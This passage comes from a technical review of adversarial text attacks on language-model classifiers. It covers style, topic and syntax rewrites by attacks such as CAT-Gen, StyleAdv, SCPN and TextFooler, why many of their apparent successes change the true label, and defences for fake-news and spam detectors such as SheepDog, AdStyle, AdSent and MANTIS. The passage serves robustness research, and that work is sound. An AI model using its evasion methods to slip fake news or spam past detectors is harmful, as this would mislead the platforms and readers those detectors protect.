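Veitch and colleagues tried both conditions as penalties while training BERT on Amazon clothing reviews. They had added a meaningless suffix to "the" and "a" in some reviews so that it correlated with the star rating. The suffix can't change the label a reader would give, so these texts are clearly valid. At best, switching the suffix changed 1.4% of the classifier's answers with the penalty that suits star ratings, and 2.8% with the other penalty.

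Passing the test does not prove invariance, because the test compares groups of texts. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10 of 100 positive reviews when they are about knives, and a different 10 when they are about phones. Its error rate is 10% for both products, but the product changes its label for 20 of the reviews. The proof also assumes that the attribute is statistically independent of everything in the text that it doesn't affect, which may not be true of real reviews.

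Still, the test is a useful check on an attack because it doesn't use a generator. If CAT-Gen's phone rewrites suggest that a classifier misclassifies praise for phones, the classifier should also make more errors on real positive phone reviews than on other positive reviews.

### Why do attacks collect invalid rewrites?

A generator that rarely changes the label can still produce a set of adversarial texts with many changed labels, because the attack keeps only the texts on which the classifier disagrees with the original label. Suppose 5% of rewrites change the true label, and the classifier labels 92% of rewrites correctly whether or not the label has changed. There are two kinds of apparent success:

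- The label stays the same and the classifier is wrong, which happens for 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.076 of rewrites.
- The label changes and the classifier is right, which happens for 0.05 × 0.92 = 0.046 of rewrites.

The total is 0.122, so 38% of the apparent successes are invalid (0.046/0.122). If m is the share of rewrites that change the label and c is the classifier's accuracy, the general formula is:

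invalid share = mc / (mc + (1 − m)(1 − c))

| Classifier's accuracy | 1% of labels change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5% | 23% | 39% |
| 92% | 10% | 38% | 56% |
| 98% | 33% | 72% | 84% |

A better classifier makes fewer real errors and recognises more of the changed labels, so a larger share of the texts that appear to fool it are invalid. This fits Zhao and colleagues' pilot study, in which readers judged fewer of the texts that fooled the best classifier to be similar to the originals.

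CAT-Gen can make the problem worse by selecting the rewrite with the highest loss, because a plain complaint will usually have a higher loss than a valid rewrite that only confuses the classifier.

Suppose the nine rewrites of a review are independent and the search always picks a recognised label change over a genuine error. The chance that at least one rewrite is a recognised label change is 1 − 0.954⁹ = 35%, and the chance of an apparent success of either kind is 1 − 0.878⁹ = 69%. About half of the apparent successes would then be invalid, up from 38% with one rewrite. With 50 rewrites, the share would be 91%. CAT-Gen's real search succeeded much less often than this calculation predicts, partly because rewrites of the same review are not independent, but the bias is in the same direction.

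StyleAdv avoids this preference by choosing the rewrite most similar to the original, but its repeated tries can also make a larger share of its successes invalid. Suppose valid rewrites fool the classifier 15.2% of the time on half of the texts and never on the other half, and 38% of first-try successes are invalid. If the attack makes up to 50 tries per text and stops at the first success, it succeeds on nearly all of the first half and on 91% of the second half, where every success changes the true label. Overall, 60% of the successes are then invalid.

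Training a generator to fool a classifier creates a similar bias. Xu and colleagues discouraged extreme scores by training their generator to aim for probabilities such as 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 1 and 0. A search could likewise choose a rewrite just past the boundary between the labels. Such texts would probably transfer less well, because a slightly different classifier might label them correctly.

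### How many rewrites pass a human check?

Qi and colleagues checked 200 adversarial texts from each of three attacks on SST-2, the film-review dataset. Three annotators judged whether each text had the same sentiment as the original, and the majority decided. Multiplying validity by the success rate against BERT gives a rough rate of genuine failures:

| Attack | Success rate on BERT | Validity | Genuine failures (estimate) |
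|---|---|---|---|
| StyleAdv | 91.5% | 49.5% | 45% |
| SCPN | 52.8% | 43% | 23% |
| GAN | 26.4% | 3% | 1% |

These estimates are rough because the paper doesn't specify which classifiers the sampled texts had fooled. The sample may include texts that fooled ALBERT or DistilBERT, and their validity may differ.

StyleAdv still leads, but mainly because it succeeds on more texts. With 200 texts per attack, the difference between 49.5% and 43% could easily be due to chance. Both figures are well below the 72% that Dyrmishi and colleagues found for word swaps, although the two studies used different questions and different texts.

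The GAN attack's 3% is close to what we would expect from a generator that doesn't preserve sentiment at all. Such a generator would still match the original's sentiment about half of the time, but the valid share of its apparent successes would be much lower. By the selection formula, if half of the rewrites change the label and the classifier is 92% accurate, only 8% of the apparent successes are valid.

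The formula also helps explain why SCPN's validity was 43% here when Iyyer and colleagues had found 77.1% on similar film reviews. They attacked an LSTM that was 83.1% accurate, while BERT was 91.7% accurate. Their result implies that about 6% of SCPN's rewrites changed the label. If the same share changed the label in an attack on BERT, validity would be about 60%, so the better classifier could account for about half of the drop. Some of the rest may come from more tries, or from the different question, since Iyyer and colleagues asked people to choose a label rather than compare two texts.

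Qi and colleagues checked validity only on film reviews. It could be higher for news topics, because a sports report rewritten in the style of the Bible is still about sport, and lower for hateful texts if the paraphraser softens the insult.

For fake news, the label stays the same if the rewrite preserves the article's claims. In Tahmasebi and colleagues' study, a misinformation expert compared 30 rewritten articles with their originals, ten for each tone. All ten neutral versions kept their facts, but only seven of the negative ones did, mostly because the language model had altered quotations to make them negative. Ten articles per tone is a very small sample. Even if 26% of neutral rewrites changed a fact, a sample of ten would include none of them about one time in 20.

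The errors also matter more for real articles than for fake ones, because an altered quotation makes a real article partly false, while a fake article with a changed detail is usually still fake. In the test where RoBERTa lost 21.5 points of F1, the real articles were the ones rewritten in a negative tone. If 30% of those articles contained altered facts, the label "real" was no longer entirely correct for that 30%.

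### What do label checks do to success rates on current models?

Lan, Liu and colleagues measured success rates before and after a label check in *DecisionRobust*, their October 2026 benchmark. It tests decision models, which take an instruction and a list of options and return a choice or a score instead of text. The tasks include sentiment classification, spam filtering and choosing a software tool for a request.

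They made 10,093 altered inputs from 1,332 originals by attacking one such model, Jev, and then tried the same inputs on five others. Most of the attacks, including SCPN, edited characters, words or sentences. For the label check, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each answered the altered question without seeing the original answer. An altered input passed only if both gave the original answer.

In the table, a success means that at least one altered version of an input fooled the model. Accuracy comes from a smaller set of unaltered inputs that Lan and colleagues selected later, so it is only a rough guide.

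| Model | Accuracy | Success rate | Success rate after check | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 97.9% | 69.7% | 36.6% | 53% |
| OpenJEV | 95.7% | 45.4% | 12.8% | 28% |
| AutoTrust | 93.2% | 48.8% | 12.5% | 26% |
| Liquid D1 | 89.4% | 51.9% | 19.5% | 38% |
| KEV | 86.5% | 49.1% | 20.0% | 41% |
| Bosun | 67.4% | 38.9% | 22.5% | 58% |

The check removed between 42% and 74% of the successes. Among the five models that the attacks did not target directly, the more accurate models generally had a smaller share of successes pass the check, as the selection formula predicts. Jev, which the attacks did target directly, doesn't fit this pattern, probably because the attacks searched for its particular weaknesses and so found more genuine ones.

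This also supports the suspicion that many of CAT-Gen's texts transferred because their labels had changed. OpenJEV and AutoTrust each seemed to fail on nearly half of the inputs, but only about a quarter of those failures passed the check.

The check also changes which attacks look strong. These are the results for Jev on 98 film-review questions:

| Attack | Success rate | After check |
|---|---|---|
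| Charmer (changes characters) | 94.9% | 59.2% |
| TextFooler (changes words) | 30.6% | 12.2% |
| SCPN (changes syntax) | 12.2% | 1.0% |
| Four plain paraphrases | 2.0% | 1.0% |

SCPN fooled Jev on 12 questions, but only one of those successes passed the check. The plain paraphrases, written by a 2026 language model, also produced one success that passed. On this evidence, changing the syntax with a 2018 generator finds no more genuine failures in a current model than ordinary rewording does. The benchmark contains no rewrites in a different style or for a different product, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of StyleAdv or CAT-Gen.

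Labels are most likely to change when they depend on small details. In a retrieval task built around negation, changing one word can easily change which passage is the right answer. On that task, the combined attacks fooled Jev on 98.0% of questions before the check and 20.4% after it.

Many genuine failures remained after the label check. Lan and colleagues selected 141 altered texts that had passed this check and a further review by GPT-5 and people. All 30 models they tested were less accurate on these texts than on the originals. For example, the accuracy of OpenAI's decision model fell from 91.4% to 77.9%. These figures do not measure how common such failures are, because the selection favoured texts that had fooled several models.

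### Which safeguards work?

Attackers and testers have four main ways to keep invalid texts out.

Similarity filters, like the one in TextFooler, are the easiest check to run, but very similar texts can have opposite labels, as "the blade is sharp" and "the blade is not sharp" do. A good rewrite can also differ a lot from the original, as it should when a knife review becomes a phone review. For changes of topic, a strict filter would therefore reject the best rewrites and keep those that barely changed the product. Filters suit changes of style or syntax better, but they are still weak. StyleAdv already chooses the most similar successful rewrite, and only about half of its texts were valid.

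A second approach uses a model of the label to steer the generator or filter its output. *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (2022) describes an attack that replaces phrases and trains a separate language model on the texts of each class. With two labels, it accepts a new phrase only if:

likelihood under the original label / likelihood under the other label > δ

The threshold δ sets how strict the filter is. The filter would catch "problem" in the knife review if the word were much more likely in negative reviews. However, the language models learn from the same kind of data as the target classifier, so they can learn the same misleading correlations. Suppose "battery" has a likelihood of 0.02 under the positive model and 0.05 under the negative one, because customers often complain about batteries. The ratio is 0.4, so with a threshold of 1 the filter would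 reject "battery" even in a sentence that praises the battery, discarding rewrites that could expose a classifier's bias against the word.

A stronger language model can act as a judge, as in *DecisionRobust*. In the example with 38% invalid successes, a judge that was right 95% of the time and made its errors independently would cut the invalid share to 3%. But a judge may mislabel the same texts as the classifier. If it were wrong about half of the genuine failures, it would discard them, including those that the most models mislabel, and the measured success rate could be too low.

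Judges can also accept invalid texts. With only two labels, random guessing will give the original answer half of the time, and a judge may answer correctly from prior knowledge even if the edit has spoiled the question. Smaller models are also less reliable. Tahmasebi and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to check whether the rewritten articles kept their facts. Its agreement with the expert was 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They concluded that such judges need to improve before they can replace people.

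Human relabelling is the most direct check, but people disagree about awkward texts. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark, asked five trained annotators to label each text and kept it only if at least four chose the original label. On SCPN's film-review rewrites, the annotators' agreement before filtering was only 0.29 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two people. After filtering, SCPN's success rate fell from 65.4% to 6.9%. The 6.9% doesn't measure how many rewrites kept their label, because the benchmark also dropped texts that failed to fool two other classifiers or were not similar enough to the original.

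The wording of the question also affects annotators' answers. Annotators who see only the rewrite, and who can answer "unclear", are less likely to be swayed by the original. By including some unmodified texts, researchers can measure how often people disagree with the dataset's own labels. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, people disagreed with the labels of about 11% of the originals.

Measuring validity doesn't require many human labels. With a random sample of 200 successful rewrites, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. Having people check every text in a training set of thousands is much more expensive, so developers are more likely to use a model to judge most of the texts. They can measure the model's errors by having people relabel a sample of the texts it accepts and a sample of those it rejects.

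## Does training on these texts make a classifier more robust?

Training on adversarial texts makes a classifier much more accurate on new texts from the same attack. The improvement often doesn't carry over to other attacks, and part of it may come from the classifier learning to recognise the generator's output.

### What did CAT-Gen's texts teach the classifier?

Wang and colleagues divided the texts that had fooled their sentiment classifier into two parts. They added one part to the training data, with the labels of the original reviews, then trained the classifier again and tested it on the other part. They did the same with texts from TextFooler and the genetic search. These are the resulting accuracies:

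| Test texts | Nothing added to training | TextFooler texts added | Genetic-search texts added | CAT-Gen texts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviews | 91.9% | 92.7% | 92.2% | 92.4% |
| TextFooler texts | 84.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 84.4% |
| Genetic-search texts | 82.9% | 88.6% | 94.6% | 83.4% |
| CAT-Gen texts | 49.3% | 52.7% | 51.2% | 92.5% |

Retraining on the same reviews alone reached 49.3% accuracy on CAT-Gen's texts, so only 43 points of the 92-point gain came from adding such texts to the training data. Adding word swaps gained only two or three points on CAT-Gen's texts, which could be due to chance with 1,000 test texts. Adding CAT-Gen's texts changed accuracy on the word swaps by at most half a point.

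The 43 points could mean that the classifier learned to ignore the product and no longer treats "fabric", for example, as a sign of a complaint. But it could also have learned to recognise CAT-Gen's output and the labels that go with it. The results on word swaps don't help decide between these explanations, because word swaps leave the product unchanged and a classifier that ignored the product would have no advantage on them.

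Simply reversing the original classifier's answer for any text that reads like CAT-Gen output would do very well on this test. There are only two labels and every test text fooled the original classifier, so the assigned label is always the opposite of that classifier's answer. If the training half was selected in the same way, a classifier could learn this crude rule while still judging ordinary reviews as before. Phrases such as "i will play this pan for hours" would make CAT-Gen's texts easy to spot. The rule would fail on rewrites that the original classifier labelled correctly, but Wang and colleagues did not report accuracy on those.

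Wrong labels make the 92.5% harder to interpret. If 44% of the texts had lost their original sentiment, a classifier that agreed with careful readers would score 56%. That many wrong labels would also be enough to explain the texts' unusual transfer. A score of 92.5% would then mean the training had taught the classifier to classify some complaints as praise. Testing it on texts in which a different generator had changed the product, with labels from human readers, would show how much of the gain is real.

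### SheepDog: the same answer in every style

Wu and colleagues ran something close to a test with a different generator, though for fake news. Their detector, SheepDog, is a RoBERTa model trained to give an article the same answer in any style. For each training article, GPT-3.5 writes a sober version (objective or neutral) and a lurid version (sensational or emotionally triggering). SheepDog's training then minimises a sum of three losses:

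total loss = news loss + style loss + reasons loss

The news loss is the usual penalty for misclassifying the original article. The style loss measures how far the predictions for the two rewrites are from the prediction for the original. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal. Suppose the detector gives the original a 0.9 probability of being fake. If it gives the sober version 0.6, the divergence is 0.23, and if it gives 0.85, it is 0.01.

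For the reasons loss, GPT-3.5 labels each fake article with whichever of four faults it has: a lack of credible sources, false or misleading information, biased opinion, or inconsistency with reputable sources. The detector has to predict these labels from the original and from both rewrites. For a real article, the correct prediction is always no faults.

These are the F1 scores when GPT-3.5 rewrites fake test articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*:

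| Detector | Test articles | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Original | 87.4 | 74.1 | 82.1 |
| SheepDog | Original | 88.4 | 75.8 | 93.0 |
| RoBERTa | Rewritten | 76.2 | 71.0 | 52.5 |
| SheepDog | Rewritten | 81.0 | 74.5 | 85.6 |
| SheepDog without the reasons | Rewritten | 80.7 | 73.7 | 84.8 |
| SheepDog without the rewrites | Rewritten | 76.7 | 71.0 | 53.3 |

The rewrites account for nearly all of the gain. The reasons add less than a point, but they also allow the detector to identify a fault when it flags an article.

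SheepDog seems to depend less on style than RoBERTa does. When the attack imitated *The Sun* instead of the *National Enquirer*, RoBERTa's F1 on LUN rose by 16 points, but SheepDog's rose by only 2. When SheepDog was trained on rewrites and reasons generated by LLaMA2-13B, it still scored 80.8, 74.0 and 81.9 on the three datasets against attacks generated by GPT-3.5. Its robustness therefore can't come entirely from recognising patterns in GPT-3.5's writing, although different language models may share some of these patterns.

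On LUN, SheepDog's score depended on the tone of its training rewrites. It scored about 86 when the lurid rewrites were sensational, but only about 77 when they were emotionally triggering. The sensational tone is presumably closer to the style of the *National Enquirer*, so some of the robustness may be limited to styles that resemble those in training.

The 11-point gain on original LUN articles is also hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues suggest that ordinary detectors learn the styles of particular publishers, and that this doesn't help on LUN because its test articles come from other publishers. But they also say they split LUN randomly, which would normally put articles from the same publishers in both the training and test sets.

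### AdStyle: new styles in every round

SheepDog uses the same four tones throughout training, but AdStyle, by Park and colleagues, trains on rewrites in newly found styles in each of its ten rounds. The rewrites keep the original labels, and AdStyle has no separate loss for agreement between versions of a text.

The table gives the average AUC against rewrites in the styles of four publishers:

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | Posts about COVID-19 |
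|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.855 | 0.845 | 0.874 |
| SheepDog | 0.901 | 0.867 | 0.963 |
| AdStyle | 0.940 | 0.872 | 0.972 |

On original PolitiFact articles, AdStyle raised the AUC from 0.936 to 0.946, so it did not appear to hurt performance in ordinary use. AdStyle's advantage was larger when labelled articles were scarce. With a tenth of the PolitiFact training data, the AUC under attack was 0.611 for ordinary training, 0.653 for SheepDog and 0.783 for AdStyle.

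This test is in one way harder to pass with a shortcut than Wu and colleagues' test. Each attack gives real and fake articles the same publisher's style, so a detector can't do well by learning that sober rewrites are fake and lurid ones real. AdStyle also held up when a different generator, Gemini-Pro, wrote the attacks, with an AUC of 0.912 compared with 0.831 for ordinary training. Its AUC was 0.946, compared with 0.888, when the attacking model was given each article's label and told to evade detection, and 0.942, compared with 0.852, when the model only summarised the article.

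SheepDog's AUC was within about 0.02 of AdStyle's in each of these three tests. The PolitiFact test set had only about 155 articles, so an AUC near 0.94 has a standard error of about 0.02, and AdStyle's lead over SheepDog there is uncertain. A detector with an excellent AUC can still flag too many honest articles if its threshold is badly set.

### AdSent: a neutral version of every article

Tahmasebi and colleagues remove the attribute, in this case tone, instead of varying it. Their detector, AdSent, is a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on articles that a language model has rewritten in a neutral tone, with instructions not to change any facts. In use, a language model first rewrites each incoming article in the same way, and AdSent then classifies the result. If the rewriting removes the original tone completely, an attacker gains nothing by changing it.

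They compared AdSent with other detectors on neutralised test articles. These are the F1 scores:

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (ordinary training) | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| SheepDog | 83.0 | 39.6 |
| AdSent | 87.8 | 78.3 |

AdSent's score on GossipCop is 78.56 in the paper's text but 78.33 in its table, and the recall figures in the same row imply about 80. These discrepancies are small compared with the gap of almost 39 points between AdSent and SheepDog.

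AdSent uses a much larger model than SheepDog, so its lead doesn't show that neutralising is the better method. The comparison needs a Llama 3.1 detector trained on the original articles, which Tahmasebi and colleagues did not include.

### Does the robustness carry over to other attacks?

SheepDog's 39.6 is surprising because its training included neutral rewrites. It labelled 96% of the neutralised fake stories as fake, but also 93% of the neutralised real ones. DeBERTa, with no special training, did much better. But SheepDog's training did help when Tahmasebi and colleagues made real articles negative and fake ones positive. Its F1 fell by 11.5 points on PolitiFact and 6.4 on GossipCop, compared with 21.5 and 16.1 for RoBERTa.

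*MANTIS* also tested SheepDog on GossipCop, using the public code, and found no such collapse. Of the articles that SheepDog classified correctly in their original form, it misclassified only 8.6% in at least one of three rewrites. The two results are compatible because *MANTIS* makes fake articles neutral and real ones sensational, so a detector that calls every neutral text fake is right about all the neutral texts in that test. Wu and colleagues' attacks use the same pairing and can't reveal this fault either, so a full test needs both real and fake articles in each style.

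Tahmasebi and colleagues tested the opposite direction too, from training on sentiment to attacks on style. They ran AdSent on the PolitiFact versions of Wu and colleagues' four attack sets, which combine these publishers:

| Set | Style of real articles | Style of fake articles | SheepDog's F1 | AdSent's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | *National Enquirer* | CNN | 81.0 | 85.5 |
| B | *National Enquirer* | *New York Times* | 79.9 | 84.4 |
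| C | *The Sun* | CNN | 82.4 | 87.7 |
| D | *The Sun* | *New York Times* | 81.2 | 86.6 |

The AdSent paper describes the sets differently, with only real articles in A and B and only fake ones in C and D. That description must be a mistake, because the paper's table reports precision and recall for both labels in every set. Singh and colleagues describe the same layout as Wu and colleagues.

AdSent's advantage is four or five of the 90 test articles in each set, which is weak evidence. For an accuracy of 74.4% on these articles, Singh and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval from 65% to 82%. The four sets contain the same articles in different styles, so their results aren't independent. SheepDog's F1 scores match those in Wu and colleagues' paper to two decimal places, so Tahmasebi and colleagues probably took them from there. Still, the result suggests that training on neutral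 text doesn't make a detector especially vulnerable to publishers' styles.

Changing the dataset lowered detection scores more than changing the attack did. A SheepDog detector trained on PolitiFact scored 66.3 on the original LUN articles, compared with 93.0 for one trained on LUN.

*MANTIS* tries to cover more attacks by training on several attributes at once. GPT-5-mini writes six versions of each training article in advance: two styles, two levels of emotion and two kinds of framing. At each training step, the method finds the version with the highest loss under the current detector, much as CAT-Gen's search does, and minimises:

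λ × loss on the original + (1 − λ) × loss on the worst version

If λ = 0.75 and the loss is 0.2 on the original and 1.6 on the worst version, the total is 0.55. With the resulting detector, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, 5.1% of GossipCop articles had at least one harmful rewrite, compared with 8.6% for SheepDog. On PolitiFact, the share was 7.5%, compared with 8.6% for the best earlier detector, a difference of about one article. These attacks use the same three attributes and the same generator as the training, so they don't test what happens with a fourth attribute.

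Results outside fake news also suggest that training improves robustness only to attacks related to those used in training. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) trained a BERT spam filter on only two attacks, one that inserts characters and one that adds invisible characters. Against other attacks of the same broad kind, the filter came within 2.3 points of one trained on all the attacks, but it remained vulnerable to attacks on how the text is encoded. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studied models that score texts, such as those that rank search results. Training them against word changes did not reliably protect them from inserted content, and training on paraphrases gave weak and inconsistent gains.

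### Imitating human attackers

Real attackers don't keep to one generator or one attribute. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) asked whether generated texts can prepare a classifier for attacks that people will write later. They used ANLI, an entailment dataset collected in rounds. In each round, crowd workers read a passage and wrote a statement about it that fooled the current classifier. The next round used a newly trained, stronger classifier.

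Sinha and colleagues trained a generator, T5, on the 16,946 human attacks in the first round. In "direct imitation", T5 receives a passage and a label and writes a new statement in the manner of the workers. In a second version, a small classifier steers T5 towards the intended label as it writes each word. Sinha and colleagues added the generated texts to the training of BERT and tested it on rounds it had not seen:

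| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 (unseen) | Round 3 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human attacks from round 1 | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| The same plus TextFooler texts | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| The same plus direct imitations | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| The same plus steered imitations | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

The gains of 7 to 11 points on unseen rounds are large, although guessing among the three labels would give 33%. Training on direct imitations of round 1 helped about as much on round 3 as collecting more human attacks did. BERT scored 38.4% on round 3 when its training data included the 45,460 human attacks from round 2.

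The TextFooler comparison is less convincing. After training on TextFooler's texts, BERT's accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs fell to 13% on SNLI and 7% on MNLI. A classifier can score this far below chance only if its answers are systematically wrong. BERT may have learned to reverse its old answers, as the CAT-Gen classifier could have, or there may have been a problem with the experiment's labels.

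Sinha and colleagues checked 100 texts from each method and found that the label was correct for 78% of the steered imitations, 51% of TextFooler's texts and 39% of the direct imitations. Training on the direct imitations still helped, perhaps because they reproduce habits of the crowd workers, such as phrases that workers tend to use in false statements, and these habits recur in later rounds. If so, some of the improvement again comes from familiarity with a source of texts, which is useful if the same people keep attacking.

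On hate speech, the classifier improved mostly on the round that the generator had imitated, where AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.84. On the two later rounds, the steered imitations raised AUC by 0.02, about one standard error. In both tasks, the later attacks were fixed in advance, so nobody tried to attack the improved classifiers, as people would in practice.

### Rewriting guided by causes

All of these methods rely on a generator that changes the attribute and nothing else. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) uses knowledge of how the data arose to improve the rewrites. Its main example is a program that diagnoses patients from clinical notes. Some doctors see mostly patients with one condition, so the program can learn to recognise the doctor's writing style instead of the illness.

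The ideal training set would contain each patient's note as every doctor would have written it. If there are N notes and K doctors, and x̂ᵢ(c) is an estimate of note i as written by doctor c, the training loss is:

augmented loss = (1/NK) × Σᵢ Σ_c loss(x̂ᵢ(c), yᵢ)

In this set, every doctor's style occurs equally often with every diagnosis, so style no longer helps to predict the label.

A simpler remedy is to give more weight to rare combinations. Suppose half of 1,000 reviews are positive and half are about phones, but only 50 are positive phone reviews. If sentiment and product were unrelated, there would be 250, so each of the 50 gets a weight of 5. Weighting adds no new reviews, though, whereas rewriting can turn positive knife reviews into positive phone reviews.

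Rewriting is better only if the rewrites are good. Feder and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

error on balanced data ≤ error on augmented data + √(log(1/δ)/N) + D + λ

D is the average distance between the generated texts for an attribute value and the texts that would really have that value. The term λ is zero if the rewrites are perfect. With 10,000 original texts and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is only 0.017, so better rewrites matter much more than additional data.

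Rewrites go wrong when the generator also changes something that usually accompanies the attribute. If one doctor mainly sees patients with high blood pressure, a language model rewriting notes in this doctor's style may add blood-pressure readings to everyone's notes. Feder and colleagues therefore give the model examples from similar patients. This works if the recorded data, such as medication and laboratory results, cover everything that affects both the choice of doctor and the content of the note, an assumption nobody can fully check.

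They also tested the method on 1,755 restaurant reviews. The attribute was whether a review mentions food, and they selected the training data so that it had a correlation of 0.72 with the rating. For each review, a language model saw reviews with matching ratings but the other attribute value, and rewrote the original to resemble them. Matching by rating should keep the model from adding praise just because the reviews that mention food are happier. These are the accuracies:

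| Training method | No added correlation | Misleading correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 85% | 64% |
| More weight for rare combinations | 84% | 68% |
| Extra reviews from a language model, without matching | 80% | 62% |
| Rewrites based on matched reviews | 84% | 75% |

Extra generated reviews made the classifier slightly worse, while the matched rewrites recovered about half of the lost accuracy. For clinical notes, Feder and colleagues worked with vectors instead of text. To imitate a particular doctor's note about a patient, they took the vector of the patient's earlier note and added the difference between the vectors of two notes about a similar patient, the second written by that doctor. On notes from outside the hospital that supplied the training data, this raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8.

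In a simulation, the method still beat the alternatives when the rewrites made only about a fifth of the intended change, which suggests it could help even with a weak generator. But the simulated errors affected only the attribute, not the information about the label, so the simulation did not test rewrites that turn praise into a complaint.

Later methods extend the idea. *CoBA* (2025) aims to counter several misleading correlations at once. It uses a language model to break a text into short subject–relation–object statements, changes some of them and builds a new text from the result. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains models that compare two answers to a question. The method creates pairs of answers that differ in a relevant property, such as accuracy, and labels the better one. It also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties.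 Neither answer fits the new question, so the model learns that their remaining differences shouldn't matter.

Variety in the training texts also seems to matter. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) reviews work on minimal edits that reverse a text's label. Classifiers trained on the edited texts often did poorly on new kinds of data, and earlier researchers blamed a lack of variety in the edits.

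### What does the training cost?

Training on these texts sometimes lowers accuracy on ordinary text, and the drop can be large. CAT-Gen, SheepDog and AdStyle did not reduce it. But the accuracy of Sinha and colleagues' BERT classifier on SNLI fell from 90% to 82% after training on human attacks, and to 75% with steered imitations. On MNLI, it fell from 86% to 77% and 66%, respectively. Losses this large would be acceptable only to a developer who expects many attacks.

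Wrong labels enter the training data most easily when developers train only on successful attacks. Even if only 5% of all rewrites change the label, 38% of the successful attacks can be mislabeled. Training on all the rewrites, as SheepDog and AdStyle do, avoids this increase. *MANTIS* is in between, because it uses whichever of six versions of an article has the highest loss. Its annotators found that about 3% of sampled rewrites had altered a claim. If the errors are independent, that rate means 18% of articles have at least one altered version, which may well be the one selected. *MANTIS* limits the damage by giving rewrites only 25% to 29% of the weight in the loss.

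AdSent needs extra computation for every incoming article, because a language model has to rewrite the article before an 8-billion-parameter model classifies it. SheepDog and *MANTIS* do all their rewriting before training, so SheepDog needs only one run of a small encoder per article, and *MANTIS* one run of its larger model. For a platform that checks millions of texts a day, AdSent's rewriting could take more computation than the classification. The rewriting model could also change a fact in an accurate article.

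A classifier that ignores an attribute also loses any legitimate evidence the attribute provides. SheepDog's scores on ordinary news show no such loss, perhaps because the additional training texts made up for it or because SheepDog still uses some stylistic clues. The loss would be severe for a program that identifies which language model wrote a text, since style is most of its evidence. Neutralising the tone would be worse still for a sentiment classifier, because it would remove the opinion the classifier is supposed to detect.
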